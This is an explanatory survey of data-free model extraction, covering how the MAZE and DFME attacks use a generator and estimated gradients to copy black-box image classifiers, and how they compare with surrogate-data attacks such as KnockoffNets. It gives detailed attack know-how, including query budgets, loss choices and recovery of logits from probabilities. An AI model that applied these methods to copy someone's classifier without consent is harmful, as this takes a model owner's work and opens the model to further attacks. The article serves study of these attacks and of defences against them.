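# Data-free model extraction: stealing image classifiers with a generator and estimated gradients

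## How a classifier can be copied through its answers

Data-free model extraction is an attack that copies an image classifier without real images. The attacker can send images to the classifier and read its answers, but cannot inspect its workings and has no images like those used to train it. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The attacker sends these to the classifier and trains a third network to give the same answers. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME), developed the attack's present form at the same time. Both papers appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021.

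The victim is the classifier under attack, and the clone is the attacker's copy. Many papers call the victim the target or teacher, and the clone the student or substitute. A query is one input sent to the victim, together with the answer it returns. The query budget is the total number of queries an attack may use.

### What the victim returns

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network turns the list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

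$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so they determine the logits only up to an additive constant.

An answer with all three percentages is a soft label, while a hard label gives only "dog" and leaves out how close the decision was and which class came second.

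Companies sell classifiers' answers through cloud platforms, where customers train models or use finished ones and typically pay per query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The customer's program sends an input and gets an output back, while the model stays on the provider's machines. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five of these services and found that four returned confidence scores along with the label. In 2016, Google let the owner of a model charge other users from $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and on BigML the same number cost between $0.10 and $5.

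Tramèr and colleagues also showed that confidence scores can reveal a classifier's weights. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone who knows the probability can reverse the conversion, so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for all of them. With 650 queries, they recovered an exact equivalent of a digit classifier that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service. When they assumed a service that returned only hard labels, their attacks on logistic regression with several classes and on neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

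Solving equations does not work for copying large networks. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that the method had worked only on networks with a single layer of 20 neurons. To copy a larger network, the attacker trains a clone to imitate its answers.

### Training on another network's answers

Before anyone used the technique for theft, engineers were already training networks on each other's answers through knowledge distillation. This transfers what a large network, the teacher, has learned to a smaller student network that needs less computation to run. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's soft labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) softened these labels further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 20$, the probabilities for the dog, cat and truck above become 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, so the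 unlikely classes have much more influence on the student's training.

The probabilities a classifier gives to the wrong classes carry information about how it groups things, which a hard label leaves out. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* uses the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

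In one variation of this experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single bias term in the network. They chose the value that gave the best test result, which inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, the result shows that a teacher's answers about other digits contain a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like. Data-free extraction goes much further, because it copies a classifier with no digits at all, but the principle is the same.

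Model extraction is distillation without the owner's consent. The attacker sends inputs to the victim model, records its answers, and trains a clone on the resulting pairs. How well this works depends on two things the attacker may lack.

Model-stealing attacks differ in the attacker's access to the victim's internals and to images. An attacker with white-box access has the victim's parameters and can run backpropagation, which computes how an output would change if any pixel or parameter changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access sees only the victim's answers. The attacker may have all or a small part of the victim's training set, surrogate data (real images from another source), or no images at all. Ordinary distillation uses the training images and often the internals too. Data-free model extraction has neither images nor internals, and Kariyappa and colleagues call the setting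 without data the hardest in which to steal a model, though they allow the attacker soft labels. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. Truong and colleagues copied a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one.

### Test sets and the measure of success

Nearly all the experiments use a handful of public image collections, which stand in for the private data of a real victim.

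| Test set | What the images show | Image size | Classes | Victim's accuracy in Kariyappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | clothing | 28 × 28, grayscale | 10 | 91.04% |
| SVHN | digits of house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 92.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | not attacked |
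| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour | 43 | 97.43% |

SVHN and CIFAR-10 both contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset because its images are much more varied.

Victim accuracy varies between papers, so authors usually report normalized accuracy, the clone's accuracy on the test images divided by the victim's. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Truong and colleagues, the victim classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and the clone 88.1%, which gives a normalized accuracy of 88.1 / 95.5 = 0.92. A clone that guesses at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so against the same victim its normalized accuracy would be 0.10, not zero.

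Normalized accuracy does not measure whether the two networks make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues use a separate term, fidelity, for how closely a clone matches its victim. With the accuracies just given, the victim and the clone could disagree on as few as 7.4% of the test images, if the clone repeated all of the victim's errors, or as many as 16.4%, if they never got the same image wrong. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who wants a free classifier, but it matters more to one who wants to study the clone to fool the victim.

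### The generator and the clone

Querying a CIFAR-10 classifier with random noise in place of real images fails to copy it. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) gave 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the networks classified most of them as bird or frog. An attacker has little to learn from answers that are nearly all the same. Kariyappa and colleagues trained a clone on noise queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, and it reached 10.00% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

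A generator is a way to find better queries. It takes a short list of random numbers $z$ (100 of them in Micaelli and Storkey's version) and turns it into an image $G(z)$. Victim $V$ and clone $C$ both classify the image, and a disagreement loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart their answers lie. Micaelli and Storkey used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i V_i \log \frac{V_i}{C_i},$$

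where $V_i$ and $C_i$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to class $i$. It is zero when the answers are identical and grows as they part. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker holds the clone fixed and adjusts the generator so that the loss goes up. In the other, the attacker holds the generator fixed and adjusts the clone so that the loss goes down. Written as a single line, the game is

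$$\min_{C} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\mathcal{L}(V(G(z)), C(G(z)))].$$

The victim stays fixed during training. The generator learns to produce images on which the clone still disagrees with the victim. As the clone improves on those images, the generator shifts to others where they still disagree.

The scheme resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator also trains against an opponent. In a GAN, the opponent is a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real images. Data-free extraction uses no real images, and the victim and clone together take the place of the discriminator. What counts as a good image depends on the current state of the clone, so it changes every round. Truong and colleagues call this "a moving target". The loss does not reward images for looking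 like recognizable objects, and most of them don't.

*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen et al., 2019) trains the generator against the teacher alone, using the teacher as a fixed discriminator and searching for images that produce the strongest response from it. This method reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training data. In the game described above, the generator instead searches for images on which the clone does poorly.

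### What worked with the victim's internals open

Micaelli and Storkey ran the full game between generator and student in 2019, for a legitimate purpose. Companies often release a trained network but not its data, and someone may still want a smaller version. They had white-box access to the teacher. In each round they updated the generator once and the student ten times, for 80,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. Their teacher, with 2.2 million parameters, scored 94.73%. A student with 0.2 million parameters reached 83.69% without seeing a real image, while the same small network scored 91.04% when they trained it on all 50,000 labelled images. On SVHN the gap was smaller, with 94.06% for the data-free student against 95.88% for a student distilled with the full training set.

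The SVHN result is the better evidence that the method needs no data. Micaelli and Storkey chose their settings on CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on SVHN, as someone without any test images would have to do.

After about a tenth of the training, most of the generated images were high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. Micaelli and Storkey argue that a student can still learn about birds and trucks from these patterns because they lie near decision boundaries, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The student has to copy these boundaries. The probabilities are consistent with this explanation. On the generated images, the teacher gave its top class a probability of about 0.8 on average, while the student gave its top class only about 0.3.

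They also took real test images that student and teacher classified alike, altered each one step by step until the student moved it into another class, and compared the probabilities that the two networks gave to the new class along the way. On CIFAR-10 the average difference was 0.22 for the student that had seen only generated images and 0.68 for a student distilled from real ones. On SVHN the differences were 0.09 and 0.64, even though the student distilled from real images was more accurate. A more accurate student can therefore match its teacher less closely, and the generated queries seem to favour a close match.

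Truong and colleagues built on this work and on a second white-box method from 2019, the data-free adversarial distillation of Fang and colleagues, which also trains a generator against a student. Fang and colleagues noticed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the generator a weaker signal as the student gets closer to matching the teacher. They replaced it with the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' outputs, because its signal weakens less.

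Almost all of this still works when the victim is a black box. In the clone's step, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the clone's parameters. The victim's answer does not depend on those parameters, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed list of numbers, obtained with one query per image. Micaelli and Storkey's student also had a loss term that compared activations inside the two networks, which a black-box attacker has to drop. Without it, their students' accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average.

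The generator's step is the one that fails. The attacker needs to know how the loss changes as each pixel $x$ of a generated image changes, and the image feeds into both networks:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}.$$

Everything on the right can be computed from the clone and the victim's answers except $\partial V / \partial x$, the victim's gradient, because backpropagating through the victim requires its parameters. Truong and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues had found the teacher's gradient indispensable early in training, because a student that starts from random parameters cannot yet give the generator a useful direction. MAZE and DFME therefore keep the term instead of relying only on the clone's gradient, which needs no extra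 queries. They estimate the victim's gradient from its answers to slightly altered images, which takes extra queries every time the generator is updated.

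## The case for attacking without data

The extra queries for the generator are worth making only if the attacker lacks enough suitable photographs to send instead. Those who favour data-free extraction argue that attackers do lack them, since images like the private ones may not exist anywhere else, and that queries are easier to get. Truong and colleagues note on their project page that an attacker who has the device a classifier runs on can usually query it without limit and at no extra cost. Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that an owner cannot protect a model just by keeping its training data secret.

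KnockoffNets, the rival method, queries the victim with surrogate data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who does not know the victim's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. They found that random images from a different source still produced a clone that worked well. If this were true of any images and any victim, a generator would waste queries. The case for using a generator therefore depends on where KnockoffNets fails.

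### How similar the images need to be

Truong and colleagues trained one victim on CIFAR-10 (95.5% accuracy) and another on SVHN (96.2%), then tried to copy each with several sets of images. They expected the clone to get worse as the images differed more from the victim's training data. They distinguished differences in format, such as grayscale instead of colour, in what the images show, and in the proportions of the same content, for example with some classes missing.

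Each attack could use at most 50,000 different images. The clone trained to match the victim's softened probabilities, and the researchers tried four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules. One image set was MNIST, which contains grayscale handwritten digits. They enlarged these to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into all three colour channels. They also sent the victim random noise as a control.

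| Images sent to the victim | Clone of the CIFAR-10 victim | Clone of the SVHN victim |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% (victim's own data) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% (victim's own data) |
| SVHN, five of the ten classes | not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

As the researchers expected, how well the CIFAR-10 victim can be cloned depends on how similar the surrogate data is to the victim's training data. A clone trained with images of house numbers is 29 percentage points less accurate than the victim, and one trained with handwritten digits misclassifies most of the test images. The only surrogate that works well is CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. Few attackers will find such a close match for a private dataset.

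The SVHN victim is much easier to copy. Noise alone produces a clone that classifies 84.1% of the house numbers correctly. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from random inputs. Images of just five of the ten digits are also nearly enough to copy the whole classifier, much as the student in the distillation experiment learned to recognize a 3 without seeing one.

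Similarity of subject does not fully explain how well a set of images works for copying a classifier. CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles worked better for copying the SVHN classifier than MNIST's handwritten digits did (96.0% against 89.5%), even though SVHN also shows digits. MNIST digits are all light strokes on a dark background, while CIFAR-10 varies a great deal in colour and texture, which probably matters more than whether the pictures show digits. The results also depend on the classifier under attack. An SVHN classifier can be copied almost perfectly with CIFAR-10 images, but a CIFAR-10 classifier is copied badly with SVHN images, although the difference between the two datasets is the same in both cases. Truong and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty of the victim's task matters a great deal, and that similarity is critical when the task is complex.

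They also wanted to vary the similarity gradually, because a handful of datasets cannot show how quickly accuracy falls with distance. To do this they blended images from the victim's data with images from a surrogate, pixel by pixel:

$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

Here $x_t$ is an image from the victim's training distribution and $x_s$ is one from the surrogate. The attacker sends the original image when $\lambda = 0$, the surrogate image when $\lambda = 1$, and an equal blend of the two when $\lambda = 0.5$. In tests against the CIFAR-10 victim, with SVHN and MNIST as surrogates, the clone's accuracy fell as the blend moved away from CIFAR-10.

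This is weaker evidence than the comparison of datasets because every blend with $\lambda < 1$ still contains a CIFAR-10 image, which the attacker is not supposed to have. A blend of a frog and a house number also differs from a real photograph that is moderately unlike CIFAR-10. The test confirms that accuracy falls between the two extremes, but an attacker cannot use it to predict how well a particular public collection will do.

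### Surrogate images, seed images and noise

Kariyappa and colleagues compared MAZE on four victim models with three attacks that do not use a generator. Their version of KnockoffNets sent the training images of one surrogate dataset to each victim and trained a clone on the victim's outputs for 100 epochs (passes through the data).

The second attack, Jacobian-Based Dataset Augmentation (JBDA), starts from a few images of the kind the victim was trained on. Kariyappa and colleagues gave it 100. The attacker trains a first clone on the victim's answers to these images, and then makes a new image from each old one:

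$$x' = x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(C(x), y)\big)$$

The formula moves every pixel by the same small amount $\lambda$, here 0.1, in the direction that increases the clone's error on the answer $y$. The gradient comes from the clone, so computing it takes no queries. The victim then labels the new images, the clone trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Kariyappa and colleagues ran six rounds, after which they saw no further improvement. If every image yields one new image per round, six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

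The third attack sent images of uniform noise. The table gives the accuracy of each clone, with normalized accuracy in brackets.

| Victim | KnockoffNets (surrogate) | JBDA | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 47.26% (0.52), MNIST | 62.65% (0.69) | 37.59% (0.41) |
| SVHN | 92.77% (0.97), CIFAR-10 | 17.16% (0.18) | 77.68% (0.82) |
| GTSRB | 89.86% (0.92), CIFAR-10 | 12.80% (0.13) | 18.61% (0.19) |
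| CIFAR-10 | 82.56% (0.89), CIFAR-100 | 25.11% (0.27) | 10.00% (0.11) |

MAZE reached between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same victims. As Truong and colleagues also found, attacks that use noise can copy an SVHN classifier fairly well but a CIFAR-10 classifier not at all.

JBDA did badly on three of the four victims, and on SVHN it did much worse than noise. Kariyappa and colleagues explain that its queries stay close to the 100 seed images, so they give the clone little new to learn from. JBDA is also a somewhat unfair baseline. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, points out that such attacks mainly aim to trace the victim's decision boundaries so that the attacker can craft images that fool it, not to build an accurate clone. Beating JBDA is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who wants a free classifier needs a generator.

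The most important comparison is with KnockoffNets, which fails badly only on FashionMNIST. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this failure to the visual difference between digits and clothes. However, they attacked the other three victims with colour photographs and do not report trying photographs converted to grayscale on FashionMNIST. The result is good evidence that MNIST is a poor surrogate for clothes, but not that an attacker with access to public image collections would have failed.

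KnockoffNets beat MAZE on traffic signs, 89.86% to 88.31%, even though it used CIFAR-10 images, which include no traffic signs, and MAZE had 30 million queries. An attacker therefore does not always need specialized images to copy a specialized classifier.

### Better clones from fewer queries

The limit of 50,000 images also complicates the comparison between surrogate data and DFME. Truong and colleagues gave DFME 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, 400 times as many as the surrogate attacks could use, and 2 million on SVHN, 40 times as many. DFME still produced the less accurate clone when the surrogate was good. On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100 images and 88.1% with the generator. On SVHN, it reached 96.0% with CIFAR-10 images and 95.2% with the generator. This difference in budgets is typical. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional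 Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MAZE and DFME need millions of queries and KnockoffNets needs thousands.

These comparisons are not quite like for like. Truong and colleagues say that the victims in the surrogate experiments were 18-layer networks, whereas DFME's 18-layer clone had to imitate a victim with 34. (The paper gives the same accuracies for both pairs of victims, 95.5% and 96.2%, so one of the two descriptions may be a slip.)

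*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) suggests how much such a mismatch can lower a clone's accuracy. The study repeated the KnockoffNets attack with 100,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Against a 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim, a clone of the same architecture reached 88.2%, and a clone from another family of networks reached 82.9%. That 5.3-point difference is about as large as the gap between CIFAR-100 queries and DFME. Going from 34 layers to 18 within one family is a smaller change, so the mismatch probably explains only part of the gap, but the size of the surrogate's lead is uncertain.

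With distant surrogates, however, the unequal query budgets favour the generator. Truong and colleagues could not copy a CIFAR-10 classifier using SVHN images and 50,000 queries, but they could using a generator and 20 million queries. They did not test SVHN images with a larger budget, for example by also sending cropped, recoloured or blended versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the generator's advantage comes from better images and how much from more of them.

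The same surrogate attack can also give different results in different papers. Using CIFAR-100 queries against a CIFAR-10 victim, Truong and colleagues reached a normalized accuracy of 0.98, while Kariyappa and colleagues reached 0.89. The victims, clones and tuning effort differed. Truong and colleagues searched over temperatures and schedules, while Kariyappa and colleagues describe a single training recipe. MAZE's lead over KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, 0.97 against 0.89, would disappear if KnockoffNets had reached 0.98 there too.

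Atli and colleagues found that the success of an attack with surrogate data also depends on the victim. When victim and clone both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, KnockoffNets reached normalized accuracies of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on traffic signs. Against smaller victims trained from scratch, these fell to 0.73 and 0.59. This helps the case for a generator, since an owner may well train from scratch. But surrogate data does not always do poorly against such victims, because Truong and colleagues mention no pretraining for theirs, and CIFAR-100 images were still enough to copy one almost perfectly. Atli and colleagues changed the victim's size, architecture and training all at once, so their experiment does not show which change lowered the accuracy.

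They also examined the clone's accuracy on each class. When they sent ImageNet pictures to the CIFAR-10 victim, it classified few of them as deer or horses. The clone did worst on these two classes, with 84% accuracy on deer against the victim's 95%, and 79% on horses against 96%. A surrogate dataset can thus fail on a class because the victim assigns hardly any of its images to that class. A generator can in principle search for such images, and so can an attacker with a larger pool of photographs, who could send more like those the victim classifies as horses.

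Truong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining the two approaches. An attacker could first train a mediocre clone on surrogate images and then use the generator to improve it.

### Valuable models and rare data

The main practical argument for data-free extraction is that public photographs, even if they are enough for CIFAR-10, may not be enough for the classifiers most worth stealing. Truong and colleagues reason that a model is often valuable because its owner has data that nobody else has, so the most valuable models are often those for which a good surrogate dataset is hardest to find. Data-free extraction would then threaten owners who feel safe because their model solves a niche task. They also conjecture, without measuring either cost, that collecting a good surrogate dataset for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

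The argument holds only if valuable models depend on rare images, surrogates for those images fail, and a generator succeeds where the surrogates fail. The DFME and MAZE papers support the second condition only with results from badly matched public datasets, such as MNIST for CIFAR-10. Both papers attack only models trained on standard public datasets, for which surrogates are easy to find, and not models trained on rare images.

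The study by Atli and colleagues comes closest to testing the second point. One of their victims grades photographs of the retina into five classes for diabetic retinopathy, a category ImageNet doesn't have. The victim was right on 71.1% of the test images and the clone on 53.5%, a normalized accuracy of 0.75, which was the worst result among their five pretrained victims. The original KnockoffNets paper had reported 0.82 for the same task, with a weaker victim. Surrogate images therefore seem to work less well on a medical task, although they don't fail completely. ImageNet has no traffic sign categories either, but the clone reached 0.97 on that task, so a subject missing from ImageNet's categories doesn't by itself make the attack fail.

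In the reverse experiment, Atli and colleagues used the retinal photographs as the surrogate data for their other four victims, and the clones scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. An attacker whose images all look alike would therefore do badly, but few attackers have only such images.

Atli and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker lacks natural images, because public research datasets, search engines and commercial data vendors can supply large amounts of unlabelled data from any domain. An attacker who knows what the victim model does can collect images of that kind and use the victim model's outputs as labels. The retinal photographs, for example, come from Kaggle, a public site for machine-learning competitions. The claim about "any domain" fits eye scans and birds better than, say, images of defects on one manufacturer's production line, and Atli and colleagues did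 not test it on data that private.

The third point, that a generator succeeds where surrogates fail, has support on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST but not on any task with rare data. Such a task would also leave the attacker without test images for choosing the attack's settings. Truong and colleagues say that their query budgets exclude the queries used to choose these settings, and that early experiments suggest the clone's accuracy can be sensitive to them. A researcher can measure the clone on CIFAR-10 test images, but an attacker with no images of the right kind can check only whether the clone agrees with the victim on images the generator makes.

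## The two founding attacks, MAZE and DFME

In both MAZE and DFME, the attacker updates the generator, then the clone, and repeats this cycle thousands of times until the query budget runs out. MAZE adds a step in which the clone trains again on old queries. DFME omits that step and measures disagreement between the clone and the victim differently.

### One round of each attack

A round of MAZE begins with 128 lists of random numbers, which the generator turns into 128 images. To update the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the generator's parameters $\theta_G$, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

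$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

The attacker owns the generator, so backpropagation gives $\partial x / \partial \theta_G$ exactly. The factor $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial x$ depends on the victim, so the attacker estimates it by sending the victim each image along with ten slightly altered copies and comparing the outputs. Altering the generator's parameters directly, without the chain rule, would take more queries because the number needed grows with the number of values being estimated. The generator has millions of parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values.

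Next the generator makes 128 new images. The attacker sends each one to the victim once, then trains the clone for one step to match the victim's answers. The attacker does this five times, with new images each time, and stores every image with its answer.

The round ends with experience replay, in which the clone takes ten more training steps on pairs from the store. This uses no new queries because the attacker already has the answers. Replay is needed because the generator keeps producing new kinds of images, and a network trained only on the latest ones tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The store holds only pairs from the clone's own training steps, and leaves out the answers collected to update the generator, although those also used queries.

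With batches of $B$ images, $N_G$ generator steps, $N_C$ clone steps and $m$ altered copies of each image, a round costs

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. For MAZE this is 128 × (1 × 11 + 5) = 2,048, and 1,408 of them go to the single generator step. A budget of 30 million lasts for about 14,600 rounds, and the clone trains on the answers to about 9.4 million of those queries.

Like MAZE, DFME takes one generator step and five clone steps per round, but it uses batches of 256 images and one altered copy of each image instead of ten. Each round uses 256 × (1 × 2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, of which 1,280 train the clone. DFME doesn't store answers for replay, so the clone trains on each one only once.

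DFME also avoids sending invalid images. A service may accept only pixel values within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and an altered copy of an image near the edge of that range could fall outside it. DFME's generator ends with a hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into that range. Truong and colleagues alter the numbers just before this step, so every copy they send is a valid image.

MAZE and DFME also train their generators with different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so a small gradient produces a small step. Adam also divides by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps don't shrink with them.

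| | MAZE | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement loss | KL divergence | $\ell_1$ distance between logits |
| Altered copies per image | 10 | 1 |
| Replay | ten steps per round | none |
| Queries per round | 2,048 | 1,792 |
| Share of queries that train the clone | 31% | 71% |
| Generator's optimizer | SGD, learning rate 0.0001 | Adam, learning rate 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 victim | 20-layer ResNet, 92.26% | 34-layer ResNet, 95.5% |
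| Clone | 22-layer WideResNet | 18-layer ResNet |
| CIFAR-10 budget | 30 million | 20 million |

### Two measures of disagreement

Within each attack, the generator and the clone share one loss. Kariyappa and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, as Micaelli and Storkey had done, while Truong and colleagues take the $\ell_1$ distance between the two sets of logits:

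$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i |v_i - c_i|$$

Here $v_i$ and $c_i$ are the victim's and the clone's logits for class $i$.

Like Fang and colleagues before them, Truong and colleagues expected the KL divergence to guide the generator less as the clone improved. When the two models' outputs are nearly the same, the KL divergence behaves like the square of their difference, so its slope shrinks as the difference does. The $\ell_1$ distance is a sum of absolute values, whose slopes don't shrink in this way.

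To make this precise, they wrote out how each loss changes with the image $x$. Suppose the clone is close to the victim, so that their probabilities for class $i$ satisfy $V_i = C_i(1+\delta_i)$ with a small relative error $\delta_i$. Then the factor $\log(V_i/C_i)$ in the KL divergence is approximately $\delta_i$. Since the probabilities always add up to one, their gradients add up to zero, and some of the terms drop out. What remains is

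$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} \approx \sum_i \delta_i \left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial C_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

for the KL divergence, and for the $\ell_1$ distance

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i \text{sign}(v_i - c_i)\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x}\right).$$

If the clone's probability for a class is within 1% of the victim's, the KL gradient multiplies that class's term by about 0.01 or less, while the $\ell_1$ gradient multiplies it by 1 or −1 no matter how close the two probabilities are.

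The softmax weakens the KL gradient further. Truong and colleagues prove that a small change in the logits never produces a larger change in the probabilities, and that the change is much smaller when the classifier is confident. By their formula, when a classifier outputs probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the probabilities move at most 23% as far as the logits.

They call their claim a hypothesis and concede that they can't prove it rigorously without further assumptions about the data or about how the clone approaches the victim. Their argument compares the two gradients term by term, which is not enough to compare the sums, because the terms of the $\ell_1$ gradient have plus and minus signs and could cancel. The difference $\partial v_i/\partial x - \partial c_i/\partial x$ may also shrink as the clone improves, in which case both gradients shrink and the KL gradient just shrinks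 faster.

Their measurements agree with the hypothesis. As the clone's accuracy approached the victim's, the KL gradient shrank considerably, while the $\ell_1$ gradient shrank more slowly and by less. They suggest that this is why attacks with the KL divergence produce worse clones. Shrinking gradients may not be the whole explanation, however, because DFME trains its generator with Adam, which should make up for much of a general shrinking of the gradients. The clone trains with SGD, which does not, so part of the harm from the KL divergence may occur in the clone's training.

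### Recovering logits from probabilities

The $\ell_1$ distance needs the victim's logits, and most prediction services return probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log V_i = v_i - \log \sum_j e^{v_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the logarithms equal the logits apart from a constant that the attacker doesn't know and that differs from image to image. Earlier black-box attacks, which alter an image until a classifier gets it wrong, avoided this problem by using the difference between two logits, in which the constant cancels, but DFME needs each logit separately.

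Truong and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the mean of the logarithms over all $K$ classes:

$$v_i^* = \log V_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log V_j = v_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j v_j$$

The unknown constant appears in both $\log V_i$ and the mean, so it cancels. This leaves the true logit minus the mean of the true logits, so the recovery is exact when the true logits have a mean of zero. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) state this condition in *MEGEX*, where they describe the same formula as the inverse of the softmax.

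The classifier in the earlier example gives dog, cat and truck probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Their logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, with a mean of −2.14. Subtracting the mean gives 2, 0 and −2. If these were the victim's logits, the recovery is perfect. If the logits were 4, 2 and 0, as in the original example, every recovered value is too low by 2, the mean of the true logits. The attacker can't tell which case is true because both sets of logits give the same probabilities.

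The common offset hardly matters in practice. Truong and colleagues found that the mean of the true logits was practically zero in ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The recovered logits were off by 0.00002 or less on average, whereas the plain logarithms of the probabilities were off by between 3.9 and 5.0, about the size of the logits. This is probably because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a common offset does not reduce it, and weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, tends to shrink the offset.

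A wrong offset would not change the clone's probabilities. A clone with logits of 2, 0 and −2 would give exactly the same probabilities as a victim with logits of 4, 2 and 0.

Using the plain logarithms of the victim's probabilities as targets would make the loss penalize differences that have no effect on the answer, although a clone that learned them would also match the victim. Suppose the victim's logits are 2, 0 and −2 and the clone has learned exactly these values. Its answer is perfect, but its $\ell_1$ distance from the logarithms −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14 is 3 × 2.14 = 6.4. The clone would also have to learn the constant that separates the logits from the logarithms, and the generator could raise the loss with images on which only this constant is far off.

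The recovery needs fairly precise probabilities. If a service rounds a small probability to zero, its logarithm is undefined, and rounding 0.0014 to 0.001 changes the natural logarithm by about 0.34.

### How much each ingredient adds

Truong and colleagues ran DFME with the KL divergence in place of the $\ell_1$ distance, and also with plain logarithms in place of the recovered logits. The clone's accuracy was:

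| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ distance, recovered logits (DFME) | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| $\ell_1$ distance, plain logarithms | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ loss and the logit recovery both matter a great deal. With plain log-probabilities, the $\ell_1$ distance does worse than the KL divergence, so switching the loss helps only if the attacker also recovers the logits. On SVHN, recovering the logits adds less than a percentage point, while the $\ell_1$ loss adds more than ten. The KL version's 84.7% is hardly better than the 84.1% that the same group obtained by querying an SVHN classifier with random noise, although that victim had fewer layers.

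In the learning curves for CIFAR-10, the clone trained with the KL divergence improved more slowly and levelled off earlier. Truong and colleagues don't say how much the figures vary between runs.

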